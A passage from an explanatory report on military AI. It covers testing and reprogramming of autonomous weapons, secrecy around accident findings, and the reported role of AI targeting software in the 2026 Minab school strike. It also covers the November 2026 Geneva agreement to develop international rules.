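That is 10,000 times the rate expected from ordinary testing, and almost all of it comes from a guess about the enemy. An adversary may also want a weapon to hit the wrong target. Senator Ruben Gallego warned that an incident could lead an allied country to withdraw American access to its bases or airspace, which would give an enemy a reason to provoke one. He asked whether the Pentagon had assessed this danger (Office of Senator Ruben Gallego, 2026).

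To deal with adaptation, Directive 3000.09 requires weapons that the military can reprogram quickly. This speed conflicts with careful testing, which the directive requires after each change. A hurried correction can introduce a new flaw, as a routine software release did in Waymo's cars. During a war, commanders may have to choose between a known weakness and a fix that nobody has fully tested.

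Realistic trials are scarce, but militaries could do more testing in peacetime, for example by running a weapon's classification software on recorded air traffic with no launcher connected. American controllers handle roughly 45,000 flights a day, so a month of recordings would contain about 1.35 million. Airliners fly predictable routes and usually answer radio queries, unlike damaged jets returning from a raid, so a low error rate on such traffic would be weak evidence that the software works in combat, though a high error rate would be a clear warning.

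Learning from accidents is even harder when the findings are secret. Investigators argued in public over the 737 MAX crashes, but much of what the military found about Patriot and the Gettysburg is classified, so engineers elsewhere cannot check their own systems for the undisclosed flaws. The Senate committee's draft would create a repository of weapon failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, which could at least spread the lessons within the Pentagon.

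Secrecy is a weak reason not to have an independent investigator. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which Congress created in 1988, oversees safety at American nuclear weapons plants and is independent of the Department of Energy, which runs them. Its staff can see classified information and still publish much of their work. A similar body could investigate accidents with autonomous weapons and publish the causes without revealing the missile thresholds.

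### The strike on the school in Minab

Many military AI systems recommend targets and leave a person to decide whether to fire. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, a strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab, Iran. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (Newsweek, November 2026) reports that Maven, an AI-enabled targeting system from the software company Palantir, helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours.

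The deaths and the use of Maven in the campaign are established, but the cause of the strike is not. Press reports citing US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its own findings by 26 November. *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (Outlook India, September 2026) reports Palantir's statement that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

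Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's language model Claude at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision, but that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had in the strike (The Next Web, June 2026, *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...*). No public evidence shows whether software proposed the school as a target, or what the person who approved the strike had checked.

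*AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that critics at a Washington hearing in September warned that AI targeting may move faster than people can authenticate the targets. A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds, but different people can check targets at the same time, so the rate alone does not prove that the checks were perfunctory. If each target takes half an hour of a person's time, the work takes 500 hours, which a team with 21 people on duty at all times could finish in a day. Planners also often prepare the opening strikes of a war well in advance.

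The information a reviewer has may matter more than the speed of the review. Suppose that ten of 1,000 target records are out of date (again an invented figure) because the use of the building has changed. A reviewer who checks the recommendations against the same records will approve all ten, however long the review takes. A reviewer who has recent images and catches nine of the ten errors will approve one. The Gettysburg's crew faced the same difficulty when looking at the display again could only confirm what they had first seen.

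Outdated records can also cause such a disaster without any AI. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade after intelligence staff put a Yugoslav military office in the wrong place on a map. The databases that should have exposed the mistake still listed the embassy at its old address. If the reports about Minab are right, AI may have made this old problem worse by producing more targets, or by making each one look better supported than it was. The experiments on automation bias make the second effect plausible, but they cannot show that it happened at Minab.

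Directive 3000.09 would probably not have required a senior review of Maven. It does not apply to systems that are not weapons, and it exempts semi-autonomous weapons from that review as long as an operator selects the targets. Whatever software the military uses, the people planning an attack must do everything feasible to verify the target, but they may not be able to tell how old the information behind a recommendation is. Showing the date of the latest image beside each target, and blocking approval if the image is too old, would directly address the reported cause.

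### The Geneva decision

On 21 November 2026, after 13 years of discussion, governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed to start developing international rules for autonomous weapons. Experts have two years to draft a text. *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (The Science Diplomat, November 2026) reports that the conference left open whether the rules will be legally binding. Opposition from big arms producers such as the United States and Russia had weakened the agreement, according to *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) by the Singaporean broadcaster CNA.

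| Participant | Position |
|---|---|
| United States | Proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement |
| Russia | Resists binding rules and considers existing law sufficient |
| States that want a treaty, including Austria and Mexico | Binding bans on some autonomous weapons and limits on the others |
| International Committee of the Red Cross | A binding ban on unpredictable weapons and on those that target people, with strict limits on the rest |
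| Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups | A treaty that bans weapons that target people and requires meaningful human control over others |

In December 2024 the UN General Assembly voted 166 to 3 for further talks on autonomous weapons, with Russia, Belarus and North Korea against. But the Geneva conference works by consensus, so one government can block a text that nearly all the others accept.

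The negotiators can build on earlier wording. In 2023 the Geneva expert group agreed that states should, when necessary, limit a weapon's types of target and the duration, area and scale of its operation, and should train its operators. Later drafts also required human judgement and control suited to the circumstances. The United States launched a non-binding declaration in 2023 under which states should test military AI rigorously throughout its life and train its users against automation bias.

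The Red Cross made the most specific recommendation on predictability in 2021, when it proposed banning autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. Applied strictly, the ban might cover some machine-learning systems whose makers cannot say how they will react to an unfamiliar object. A supervised missile defence could remain lawful, as long as people could intervene in time. The events of 2003 suggest that their ability to intervene would need a separate test, with crews who do not know that a false track is coming.

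What the new rules achieve will depend largely on their definitions. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) attributes the problem to disagreement over even what "autonomous weapons" means. The Geneva talks have focused on weapons that select and engage targets without human intervention. If a person chose the target in Minab on a computer's recommendation, even a binding treaty on such weapons would not have covered the strike.
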